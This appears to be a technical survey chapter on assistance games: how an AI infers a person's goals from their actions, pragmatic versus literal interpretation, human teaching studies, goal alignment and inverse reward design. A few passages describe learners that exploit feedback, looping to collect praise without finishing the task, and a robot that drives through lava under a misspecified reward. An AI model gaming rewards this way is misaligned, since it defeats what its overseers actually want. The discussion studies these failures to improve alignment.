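In one example, a person and an AI have placed two blocks and have two more to place. The person places one and then the AI places the other. Each block can go on the left or on top. Shape A needs both blocks on the left, and shape B needs one on the left and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

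| Person's block | AI's block | Reward if the person wants A | Reward if the person wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Left | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

At level 0, a perfectly rational person who wants A places their block on the left. Someone who wants B can start with either position, so they choose at random.

The literal AI at level 1 expects this behaviour. Let b be its prior probability that the person wants A. If it sees a block on top, it concludes that the person wants B, because nobody who wanted A would do that. If it sees a block on the left, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

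b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

Making the person more rational can't raise this figure, because the calculation already assumes they never make a mistake. With b = 0.25, the AI's belief in A rises to at most 0.4. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, an undergraduate thesis on the same result, attributes this limit to the assumption that the person acts in isolation while the AI only watches.

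At a belief of 0.4, placing the last block on the left has an expected reward of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and placing it on top has 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the AI places it on top and completes shape B. If the person had started on top, the AI would have been certain that they wanted B and placed its own block on the left, which also makes B. Someone who wants A gets the wrong shape either way. The literal AI makes this mistake exactly when b is below 1/3, because its belief then stays under one half.

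A higher prior changes which people get the wrong shape. With b = 0.5, the literal AI's belief in A after a block on the left is 0.67, so it puts its block there too. Everyone who wants A now gets it, but half the people who want B also start on the left, and the AI makes the wrong shape for them. At either prior, the AI makes the right shape for three people in four.

The ceiling depends on how many equally good actions each goal allows. If the true goal has k of them and the only other possible goal has m, an action that is among the best for both raises the AI's belief in the true goal from b to at most m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)). In the block example, k = 1 and m = 2. If the other goal had ten equally good openings, a person pursuing it would choose this one only a tenth of the time, so seeing it would be better evidence for the true goal and would raise the AI's belief from 0.25 to 0.77.

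### How equal actions come to mean different things

The person at level 2 considers how the literal AI will react. They expect it to update its belief as above and then choose its action with some randomness, using the Boltzmann formula with its own β, written βᴬ. With βᴬ = 1 and b = 0.25, the literal AI places its block on the left with probability 0.40 if the person started on the left, and 0.88 if the person started on top. This gives the person's two openings the following values.

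| Person's block | Value if they want A | Value if they want B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B is no longer indifferent between the two openings and should start on top. Both are equally good for building the shape, but a block on the left leaves the AI unsure and a block on top doesn't. Someone who wants A should still start on the left.

When the pragmatic AI at level 3 sees a block on the left, it infers that a person who wanted B would have started on top, so this person must want A. In the limit of perfect rationality, it becomes certain of this after one action, even if it had assigned A a very low probability. It then places its own block on the left and completes the shape.

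The two openings can become signals without prior agreement because they were not equally informative at the start. For the literal AI, a block on top already ruled out A, so people who want B had a reason to prefer that opening. Once they prefer it, the other opening can signal A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a focal point, an option people converge on because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet. Here, the behaviour of a person working alone serves as the focal point.

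This also explains why the reasoning can't help in Hadfield-Menell's lava example, where several routes to a target are equally good whether the person likes lava or not. A literal AI learns nothing about that preference from any of the routes, so the person at level 2 has no reason to prefer one, and the pragmatic AI can't infer anything from their choice.

Real people are not perfectly rational, so it matters how quickly the AI's certainty grows with β. For b = 0.25 and βᴬ = 1, the formulas give these beliefs in A after a block on the left:

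| Person's β | Literal AI | Pragmatic AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The pragmatic AI hardly does better with an erratic person, but at β = 2 its belief is already above one half, so it builds the right shape.

These numbers depend on how much randomness the person expects from the AI. If they expect a literal AI that always takes its best action, both openings lead to shape B when b = 0.25. Someone who wants A gets 0 either way and someone who wants B gets 2 either way, so neither has a reason to signal. A little randomness in the AI's response breaks the tie, but with βᴬ = 10 the better opening is worth only 0.036 more than the other, whichever shape the person wants. A person with β = 10 will often miss a difference this small, so the pragmatic AI's belief in A reaches only 0.32,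 which is lower than the literal AI's. The person would need a β of about 100 to raise the pragmatic AI's belief above 0.9.

The opposite assumption causes trouble too. If the person expects the AI to respond almost at random, someone who wants B gains almost nothing by making this clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the signals still work in both extremes if the person's β grows fast enough, but I would not rely on this limiting result for a person in a kitchen. The pragmatic AI has to assume how reliable the person thinks it is, and at realistic levels of rationality, whether pragmatic interpretation helps can depend on this assumption.

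### When one action is enough

The theorem gives two conditions under which this reasoning solves the whole game. They concern the person's best actions at level 2, when both players are close to perfectly rational:

- Each possible goal has its own best actions, and none of them is also a best action for another goal.
- Each of these actions still lets the pair earn as much as they could have if the AI had known the goal from the start.

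Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call games that meet both conditions action-separable. In such a game, the level-2 person and the level-3 AI are the best possible pair for the rest of the task, not just for the next step. The first condition ensures that the person's action identifies the goal, so the AI is certain of it from then on. The second ensures that the pair loses nothing by sending the signal and can carry on as if the AI had always known the goal. No pair of strategies can do better, whatever the goal. Since the players share one reward, neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

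The block example meets both conditions. Left followed by left earns 2 for a person who wants A, top followed by left earns 2 for a person who wants B, and 2 is the most anyone can earn.

An algorithm can check the conditions and find the signals in one pass. It computes what a person alone would do, what a literal AI would conclude from each action, and how that AI would respond. It then finds the person's best actions for each goal. If two goals share one of these actions, or if an action lowers the pair's payoff, it reports that the game is not action-separable. Otherwise it returns a list matching actions to goals, and the AI only has to look up the action it sees to find the goal. The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, which is no worse than planning for an AI that already knows the goal.

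The first condition is quite restrictive, because goals that share no best actions can't outnumber the actions available to the person. For the cooking game with ten dishes and four actions per player, the algorithm would need only about 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 steps, but it would always find that the game doesn't qualify. A game also doesn't qualify if θ can vary continuously and the person has a limited number of actions. The paper's two shapes and two positions are close to the best case.

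When one action is the best choice for several goals, seeing the person take it can rule out other goals but can't show which of these several the person has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this split leverage. The AI would have to stay uncertain about the remaining goals and learn more from later actions. Their paper leaves the extension to several steps for future work.

The second condition excludes games where teaching the AI means giving up some immediate reward, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game, where the best demonstration is sometimes slightly inefficient.

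Games outside this class probably have no comparable shortcut. The 63% limit that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for repeated games holds for every efficient method if the complexity classes RP and NP are different, which is a standard conjecture.

In the same work, halving the average shortfall per round takes about 4 times as many rounds if the two players start with an agreed rule for translating sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the AI, and 16 times as many if they don't. Unlike the AI in the block example, the AI in this setting also sees the reward after every round, which gives it a way to notice that it has misread a signal.

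### Whether people send and read such signals

People do choose examples for what they will teach. Shafto and colleagues tested their theory with 73 students in a game about rectangles. Some students marked points inside or outside a hidden rectangle to show a learner where it was. They put the inside points overwhelmingly in the corners, although any other point inside would have been just as correct. Students who were told that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. People drew different conclusions from the same evidence depending on where they thought it came from, and a pragmatic AI would need to do the same.

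People did something close to the level-2 and level-3 reasoning above, with the roles changed, in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026). A designer knows which key opens which door and puts the keys on trays around a room. The keys look identical, so a player who wants the fruit behind the doors has to guess which door each key opens. A literal designer would put each key where it saves the player the most walking, while a pragmatic designer would also consider what the player will infer from where the key is.

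The pragmatic model's predictions correlated at 0.954 with the choices of 60 designers, compared with 0.316 for the literal model. In one room, the most convenient tray for a key was equally close to both doors, and a slightly less convenient tray was less ambiguous. Designers split between the two trays, as the pragmatic model predicted. Those who chose the less ambiguous tray gave up a little convenience to teach, which the theorem leaves out.

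A further 50 people saw the designers' most common layouts and rated which door each key opened. In one room, the key was the same distance from both doors, so a literal player would consider them equally likely. The participants favoured one door, apparently because a designer who meant the other would have put the key closer to it. As with the block on the left, they inferred more from the key's position than distance alone would suggest. Over all the rooms, the pragmatic model had a smaller advantage, with a correlation of 0.949 compared with 0.906 for the literal model, because distance was usually a good guide. Ying and colleagues chose each model's parameters to fit these data, so the correlations probably overstate how accurate both models are.

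Kumar and Steyvers (2023) ran the closest human test of an assistance game in *Help me help you*. They paired people online to move coloured blocks between rooms. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to a certain room, and the other could either make a move to help or pass. There were 48 possible goals, so a single move could rarely identify the right one. In one layout, two different moves each brought the goal one step closer. Moving an uncovered blue block to the target room was consistent with 6 goals, while taking a green block off another blue block was consistent with 12.

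In 800 games played by 80 pairs, the players with the secret goal tended to open with moves that ruled out more goals than a randomly chosen useful move, even though nobody had asked them to teach. Their helpers chose to pass on more than 40% of their first turns and helped more as the game went on. This suggests that the helpers treated an opening move as partial evidence and waited for more, although Kumar and Steyvers note that some may just have been unsure which goals were possible.

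In all three studies, people were told or could assume they were dealing with other people. They may not expect an AI to take a hint as well as a person would. Malik and colleagues had people cooperate with a robot in a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary. They found some signs that people taught the robot through their actions and that a pragmatic robot made better use of this teaching than a literal one.

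## What if the person is not teaching, or misjudges what the AI believes?

A pragmatic AI can draw the wrong conclusion if the person was just doing the task and wasn't trying to inform it. It can also go wrong if the person is teaching but misjudges what the AI believes, because they will explain things it already knows and leave out things it doesn't.

### Do people teach?

People act differently when they know someone will learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited 60 people to move around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned one if a partner, who would see their moves, did well at the same task. To reach a goal above and to the right, a person can go up first or right first, but going right first looks like heading for a different goal in the lower right. On such trials, the people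 who were showing took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

A second experiment, with another 60 people, was about values that carry over to new places. The grid had tiles in three colours, and stepping on a tile was either harmless or lost the person 2 points, depending on its colour. People who were doing the task took efficient routes to the exit. People who were showing it wandered across the harmless colours and sometimes went round in loops to make clear that these were safe. On average, they returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing the task. The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It inferred the true rewards more accurately from the routes of people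 who were showing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same benefit with a simulated teacher who knew the algorithm, but the people in this experiment knew nothing about it.

People also seem to use rewards and punishments to send messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, had 39 people train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the person responded with anything from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Most people rewarded steps in the right direction, which makes sense if the dog takes a treat to mean "correct". But a dog that only wants treats can do better by never going home. It can walk most of the path, cut back through the garden to the start and repeat, and this loop earned an average total of 1.20. Of the 39 people,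 36 gave feedback with at least one loop that such a dog could exploit.

An AI that tries to collect as much praise as possible could therefore learn to go in circles, even though the person's praise was sensible. It should instead treat the praise as evidence about which actions the person wants, but the right interpretation varies between people. About 15 of the 39 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction.

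The learners in these experiments were other people or imaginary dogs, but people also change their behaviour to teach an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $1 to $3, but the two groups responded to offers of $4 to $6 in about the same way. In a second experiment, people also rejected more low offers when only others would meet the AI. Rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents, because the researchers paid out 5% of one randomly chosen round.

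A literal AI trained on these choices would overestimate how much money people give up to avoid an unfair split when nobody is learning from them. But if the AI's job is to propose splits, the altered choices may be a better guide to what people want from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports similar changes across five studies. The change lasted even after the researchers told people that their choices no longer trained an AI, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university. So knowing whether a person has a reason to teach is not enough to know whether they are acting like a teacher.

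### Which mistake costs more

An AI that can't tell whether someone is teaching has to risk either taking a teacher's actions literally or treating someone's actions as lessons when they aren't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the second mistake is at least as bad as the first.

In their example, an AI watches someone cross a park and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

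Suppose the AI starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement. A literal AI raises the probability to 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. A pragmatic AI becomes certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was teaching, the literal AI is too cautious but still favours the right answer. If they weren't teaching and just happened to take the pavement when grass was allowed, the pragmatic AI is wrongly certain that it is forbidden.

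The next table gives the average squared error in each AI's probability that grass is allowed, when grass is allowed half the time.

| Person | Literal AI | Pragmatic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not teaching | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Teaching | 0.056 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan show that this order holds in every game where the person and the AI share a payoff U:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pragmatic)

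The first and last steps hold because each AI responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because a teacher, under the paper's definition, does at least as well with a literal AI as someone who acts alone does. The teacher doesn't have to be perfectly rational for this.

The asymmetry comes from what the person does. A person who teaches chooses actions suited to a literal AI, so a literal AI benefits even though it doesn't recognise the teaching. When the AI wrongly assumes the person is teaching, it adjusts how it interprets their actions, and the person has done nothing to compensate for that adjustment.

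The theorem doesn't settle which AI to build, because it compares two mistakes without accounting for how often each occurs. In the park, pragmatic reading reduces the error by 0.056 when the person is teaching and raises it by 0.083 when they aren't. It is therefore better on average if more than 60% of people teach. An AI that knew this proportion could do better by using it in Bayes' rule. At 60%, either fixed reading has an average error of 0.100, while an AI that used the proportion would have an error of 0.083.

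### Pragmatic reading with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured tiles. The AI had to guess which of the eight combinations of harmless and harmful colours was correct. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic AI did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal AI did with people who were. But the pragmatic AI also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The theory predicts a clear advantage for the pragmatic AI in that case, and it had one when the researchers simulated the teachers.

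Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does. The non-teaching model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic AI's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal AI's hardly changed. The pragmatic AI would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

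Milli and Dragan tested whether a better model of the teacher would help the pragmatic AI. In their mixture, each action comes from the teaching model with some probability and from the non-teaching model otherwise. An even mixture predicted people's routes far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic AI guessed the rewards no better with it than before.

They explain that a model can predict actions better but reveal values less well. Their proof uses nine invented observations, which could come from a kitchen. Of three people who care about the quality of their tea, two start by fetching the ladder and one by filling the kettle. Of six people who don't care, four start by taking the near leaves and two by filling the kettle, so only filling the kettle is ambiguous. One model correctly predicts that a third of each group starts with the kettle. If the AI gives the two groups equal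 prior odds, this model leaves it undecided about anyone who fills the kettle. A second model wrongly predicts that two thirds of the people who don't care start with the kettle. It predicts actions less well, but it leads the AI to think that someone who fills the kettle is more likely not to care, which is right for two of the three people who fill it.

In this example, the second model gives better inferences because its error offsets another error, the AI's equal prior odds. With prior odds of one to two, which match the group sizes, the first model would give better inferences as well as better predictions. But a model can also predict better by capturing habits unrelated to values, so researchers who choose the model that best predicts a person's next action may not be choosing the one that best identifies what the person wants.

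Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pragmatic reading for a different reason. They argue that a pragmatic AI responds more to what the person does, even if its model of the person is inaccurate, and this gives the person more control over the outcome. In their block game, with a prior of 0.25 for shape A, the literal AI makes the right shape for 75% of people, whether or not they teach. The pragmatic AI makes the right shape for everyone who teaches, but for only 62.5% of those who don't, because half of the non-teachers who want B happen to open with the move the AI interprets as A.

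Both sides can be right about this game. Pragmatic reading is worse for people who don't teach, as Milli and Dragan's theorem implies, but anyone who gets the wrong shape can get the right one next time by starting with the other move. With the literal AI, no first move works for someone who wants A until the AI's prior shifts. The argument therefore depends on whether people notice how the AI reads them and adjust. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a theoretical argument and a simulated example, without human participants. Milli and Dragan's test can't show what people would do with practice, because Ho and colleagues' participants got no feedback while teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest looking for AIs that are easier to teach, which might be simpler ones.

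### When the person has to guess what the AI believes

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops Fisac and colleagues' assumption that the person knows what the AI believes. The person instead keeps an estimate B̂ of the AI's belief B, and B̂ replaces B in the formula for the person's choices. If the estimate is wrong, the person may correct a misunderstanding the AI doesn't have, or fail to correct a real one. The person can improve the estimate by watching the AI, because its actions depend on its beliefs.

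The number of beliefs the AI might hold is infinite, since each is a set of probabilities over all the candidate values. Li and colleagues therefore use a particle filter, which tracks an unknown quantity with a limited list of guesses, called particles. Here each particle is one complete belief that the AI might have, and the list has 100 of them. It works as follows:

1. Draw 100 possible beliefs from a prior over what the AI might think at the start.
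2. After each turn, update every particle as the AI would have updated that belief after seeing the person's action.
3. When the AI next acts, weight each particle by how likely an AI with that belief would be to act that way.
4. Draw a new list of 100 from the old one, copying particles in proportion to their weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

In the tea example, suppose the owner has no idea how likely the AI thinks it is that they care about quality, so their 100 particles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the values used earlier, the AI's best action is to fetch the ladder if its probability is above 0.2 and to use the near leaves if it is below. If the AI reaches for the near leaves, only about 20 particles remain, and the owner knows that it has misunderstood them. If it fetches the ladder, about 80 remain, and the owner knows that it will make the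 right tea today but has little idea how sure it is. Many different beliefs lead to the same action, so the person may have to watch for a long time to tell them apart.

The method also needs a single estimate, B̂, for the choice formula. As printed, the paper's rule for updating this estimate multiplies the probability of every θ by the same number, which would leave the estimate unchanged. Averaging the particles would be the natural alternative.

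Li and colleagues ran simulations in two environments. In ChefWorld, the person has a recipe in mind, both players pick an ingredient at each step, and they earn a reward when their choices fit the recipe. In GridWorld, both move around a grid with several landmarks, each of which the person likes (+1) or dislikes (−1), and the rewards elsewhere depend on the distances to these landmarks. The simulated person had β = 1 in the main runs, and the researchers compared their method with three others:

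- a version of Malik and colleagues' algorithm that assumes a perfectly rational person
- a version of the same algorithm that allows for errors but ignores the person's estimate of the AI's belief
- a method that learns how to coordinate without an explicit model of how the person chooses.

In ChefWorld, the new method gave the AI the most confidence in the right recipe. It also earned the most reward in the two larger kitchens, one with 8 recipes and 5 ingredients and the other with 10 recipes and 6 ingredients. The AI that assumed the person was perfectly rational did worst, because it treated the person's mistakes as deliberate. In GridWorld, the new method again came closest to the person's true values, but the estimates fluctuated more over time. The comparison with the second algorithm is the most informative, because the two methods differ mainly in whether they represent the person's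 estimate. All the results are averages over ten runs, which is a small number given how erratically the players behaved.

### Agreeing about beliefs without agreeing about values

Li and colleagues also tested how rational the person has to be. They started the person's estimate of the AI's belief at a random, wrong value and had the two play ChefWorld for 500 steps. The estimate matched the AI's belief after about 80 steps at β = 10, about 140 at β = 5 and about 260 at β = 1. At β = 0.5, it never settled. The AI learns little from a person that erratic, so its belief keeps changing, and the person can then infer little about that belief from the AI's actions.

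A correct estimate doesn't mean that the AI has learned the person's values. An owner can know perfectly well that an AI is undecided between two teas and still do nothing to settle the matter. For the AI to identify the true θ, the person has to keep acting in ways that are more likely under θ than under any alternative θ′. Formally, the sum

Σₜ log [ P(aᴾₜ | θ) / P(aᴾₜ | θ′) ]

has to grow without limit. An action that suits both recipes, such as adding an ingredient they share, adds nothing to it.

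The simulations showed this gap. The person's estimate matched the AI's belief at β = 1, 5 and 10, but the AI's confidence in the right recipe varied. It was higher at β = 5 than at β = 10, even though the person's estimate settled sooner at β = 10. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people are worse at producing informative actions. This is possible, because a person who never makes mistakes may act the same way for several recipes. But in their model the value of an action includes its effect on the AI's belief, so a more rational person should also be better at choosing when to teach. The success rates Fisac and colleagues reported rose steadily with β. With ten runs at each setting, chance or the approximations in the algorithm could also explain the difference in the AI's confidence.

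A larger problem is that the AI's planning ignores the error the method was designed to handle. The AI needs B̂ to interpret the person's actions, but it can't see B̂, so Li and colleagues substitute the AI's actual belief B. They justify this by arguing that the two will eventually be equal. Until then, the AI interprets every action as if the person already knew what the AI believed.

An owner might say only "tea" because they think the AI knows their taste. If the AI is unsure and assumes the owner knows this, it will reason that someone who cared about quality would have said so, and it will make the poor tea. To avoid this, the AI would have to consider several possible values of B̂ together with θ, which makes planning harder. At β = 1 in ChefWorld, the mismatch lasted for about 260 steps, so an AI could misread a real user for a long time.

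### How well people track what a learner knows

The people in Li and colleagues' experiments were simulated and knew how the AI updated its belief. Real people have to judge a learner from what it does, and they are quite good at judging how well it performs. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over several days, whatever feedback it got. People's daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its programmed ability. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before had a correlation of only 0.44. People could see the dog's mistakes, but an AI's belief may not affect its actions until the person has stopped watching.

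Teachers can find it hard to imagine what a learner might wrongly believe. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues found that adults gave good examples in a simple teaching task but failed to rule out ideas that beginners found plausible, yet were confident that they had taught well. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people taught patterns by making necklaces. A model based on the learner's beliefs explained their choices better than one based only on a preference for simple examples, but their necklaces were still simpler than the first model predicted. An AI that expected ideal lessons from these teachers could read too much into what they left out.

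People may also be wrong about what the learner can perceive. *Show or Tell?* compares teaching by demonstration with teaching in words when teacher and learner perceive different things. The mismatch harmed verbal teaching more than demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions. All three studies concern human learners. People may misjudge an AI more, since they can't use their own experience of learning as a guide.

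Ho and colleagues also tested whether people change how they teach when their approach isn't working. In three studies with 180 participants each, people trained virtual learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners took rewards as signs of what the person wanted, and others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People taught the first kind easily but often struggled with the second, which learned to stay on the path and then walked back and forth collecting praise without entering the house. Simulated teachers who mainly rewarded reaching the house could train both kinds. In the two studies where the learners were dogs, the researchers found no evidence that people cut the rewards for intermediate steps more when the dog was exploiting those rewards. People could see that the dog wasn't going home, but they kept teaching as if it took rewards as signs of what they wanted.

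## What if the person's instructions rest on wrong beliefs about what the AI can do?

A person who knows exactly what an AI believes about their taste can still give it bad instructions, because they may be wrong about what it can do or how it will do the task. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the term "goal alignment" for the problem of serving such a person. They borrow their approach from human-aware planning, where an AI keeps both the true model of a task and the person's model of it.

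### Working out the goal behind a plan

Mechergui and Sreedharan leave out rewards and chance. A state is a list of facts that are true, such as "the tea is made". Each action has preconditions, and it makes some facts true and others false. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end of the plan. The person has a full goal G\* but states only part of it, the request G, which they choose using their own model of the AI.

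A request is misaligned if the AI has at least one plan π that achieves everything in the request but not everything in the full goal:

G ⊆ result(π), but G\* ⊈ result(π)

Here the result is the list of facts that hold after the plan is carried out in the AI's true model. The definition is strict because it counts plans the AI would never choose. For example, "Make tea" is misaligned if the AI could use the poor leaves, even if it would always use the good ones because they are nearer.

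In the earlier tea example, the owner's plan has the AI climb a ladder to the good leaves. The AI can't climb, but we can suppose it has an extending arm that reaches the top shelf. The AI simulates the plan in the owner's model, in which it can climb, and lists what is true at the end. The tea is made, it contains water, the AI used the good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the AI has climbed it. If the plan would have satisfied the owner, everything they want is on this list.

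The AI can't make the whole list true, because the list includes climbing the ladder. It therefore has to work out which facts the owner wanted and which were only by-products of the plan.

The length of the plan is a clue. Suppose the owner knows about the near leaves. In their model, the AI could make tea in two steps, by taking those leaves and making the tea. Their plan has five: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. A fact is more likely to be part of the goal if wanting it would explain the extra steps:

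P(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β · |length of the person's plan − length of the shortest plan for G and f|)

Both lengths come from the person's model. With β = 1, the facts get these weights:

| Fact | Shortest plan for tea and this fact | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The AI used the good leaves | 5 steps | 1 |
| The AI climbed the ladder | 5 steps | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 steps | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 steps | 0.05 |

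The owner's plan makes equal sense whether the owner wants good leaves or wants the AI to climb a ladder, so the AI has to ask which it is. The AI gives water a low weight even though the owner surely wants it, but every plan for tea includes water anyway.

These weights depend on the rest of the owner's model. If the owner thinks the near leaves have run out, the shortest plan for any tea has five steps. Every fact then gets a weight of 1, and the ladder is no longer evidence that the owner cares about quality.

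### Asking about the rest

Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't work, because people leave out things they can't imagine being otherwise. Nobody asks for tea made with water. The AI instead asks about one fact at a time, such as whether it matters that it uses the ladder. It begins with the questions whose answers seem most likely to settle whether it can achieve the goal, and it stops in any of three cases:

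- The person wants something the AI can't do.
- The AI can't achieve the request and all the facts the person has confirmed together.
- The AI finds a plan that achieves the request, the confirmed facts and everything it hasn't yet asked about.

In the worst case, the AI asks about every fact on the list, so it always finds an acceptable plan if there is one.

For the tea task, the AI should only need to ask whether the owner insists on the ladder. If they do, the task is impossible, and if they don't, the AI can do everything else. Yet Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, with a maximum of 8. That average is close to the 4.5 expected from asking eight questions in random order until the ladder came up. This may be because the ladder has a weight of exactly 1. If the algorithm treats that weight as a probability, its formula scores every question equally,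 so the order is random.

The researchers also used 25 standard planning problems from five domains. They created each request by removing one random fact from the problem's goal. For the person's model of the AI, they deleted some of the actions' preconditions and some of the facts that actions make false, so the simulated person tended to overestimate what the AI could do.

| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the others | Average facts the AI could have asked about |
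|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the AI could achieve everything the person expected and didn't need to ask. In the others, it often asked many questions, and few owners would answer 29 questions about one errand. The only baseline was asking about every fact. A fairer baseline would be asking in random order and stopping by the same rules, which would show whether ranking the questions helps.

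Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers generally believe that the hardest of them have no fast solution. The proof starts from any ordinary planning problem and adds to the person's model one imaginary action that achieves the goal immediately. The person's plan is to take that action, and the AI may ask about every fact. An acceptable plan then exists exactly when the original problem has a solution, so goal alignment is at least as hard as planning. The difficulty in this proof comes from planning, so the AI would face it even if the person understood the AI perfectly.

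### Rewards written for a different environment

People who write rewards have the same problem, because they choose a reward with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never considers lava. When the robot encounters lava in the real world, it drives through it, because its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

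Their solution treats the written reward θ̃ as evidence about the true reward θ. The AI assumes that the designer picked a reward that would work well in the environment she had in mind:

P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β · E[R(ζ; θ)])

The average is over the paths ζ that an AI pursuing θ̃ would take in that environment. The intended environment had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever the true reward for lava was. The written reward therefore leaves the AI as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

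An AI's uncertainty about the reward doesn't help if it plans for the average reward. If lava is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, its average value is 0, and the AI takes the short route through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the AI sample several possible rewards and plan for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the AI using inverse reward design had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. When lava appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern in 50 sensor readings, it also did better than an AI that took the reward literally. Both AIs did worse when a classifier sorted the terrain first. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal AI. The AI using inverse reward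 design had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the classifier's labels and not directly on the sensor readings.

An AI that cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also treats the designer's mistakes as random, and the researchers did not test it with real designers.

### Wants as limits on what the AI visits

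Inverse reward design allows the designer to be wrong about the environment but assumes that one true reward applies both in that environment and in the real world. Mechergui and Sreedharan drop this assumption in their work on expectation alignment. They treat a reward as a tool the person uses to get certain behaviour, and they describe that behaviour separately from the reward.

Their description uses occupancy frequency, x(s, a), which measures how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If γ = 0.9 and the AI is certain to visit a state exactly once, two steps after the start, that state's frequency is 0.9² = 0.81. Each of the person's expectations sets a limit on the total frequency of some set of states. "Never enter the bedroom" means a frequency of 0, and "go to the kitchen at some point" means a frequency above 0. People don't have to think in these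 numbers, as long as the numbers can express what they want.

The person also has beliefs about which policies the AI might choose for a given reward. Two definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the AI might choose would meet all their expectations in their own model.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the AI's true model breaks an expectation.

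This definition counts only policies that an optimal AI could choose, unlike the definition of a misaligned goal. A person can reason correctly and still write a misspecified reward, because the reward would produce exactly what they want if the world were as they believe.

### When no single reward is right

Suppose an AI can press one of two switches and can't act after that. The right switch leads to a safe state and the left switch to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the safe state but mistakenly thinks the left switch leads to it.

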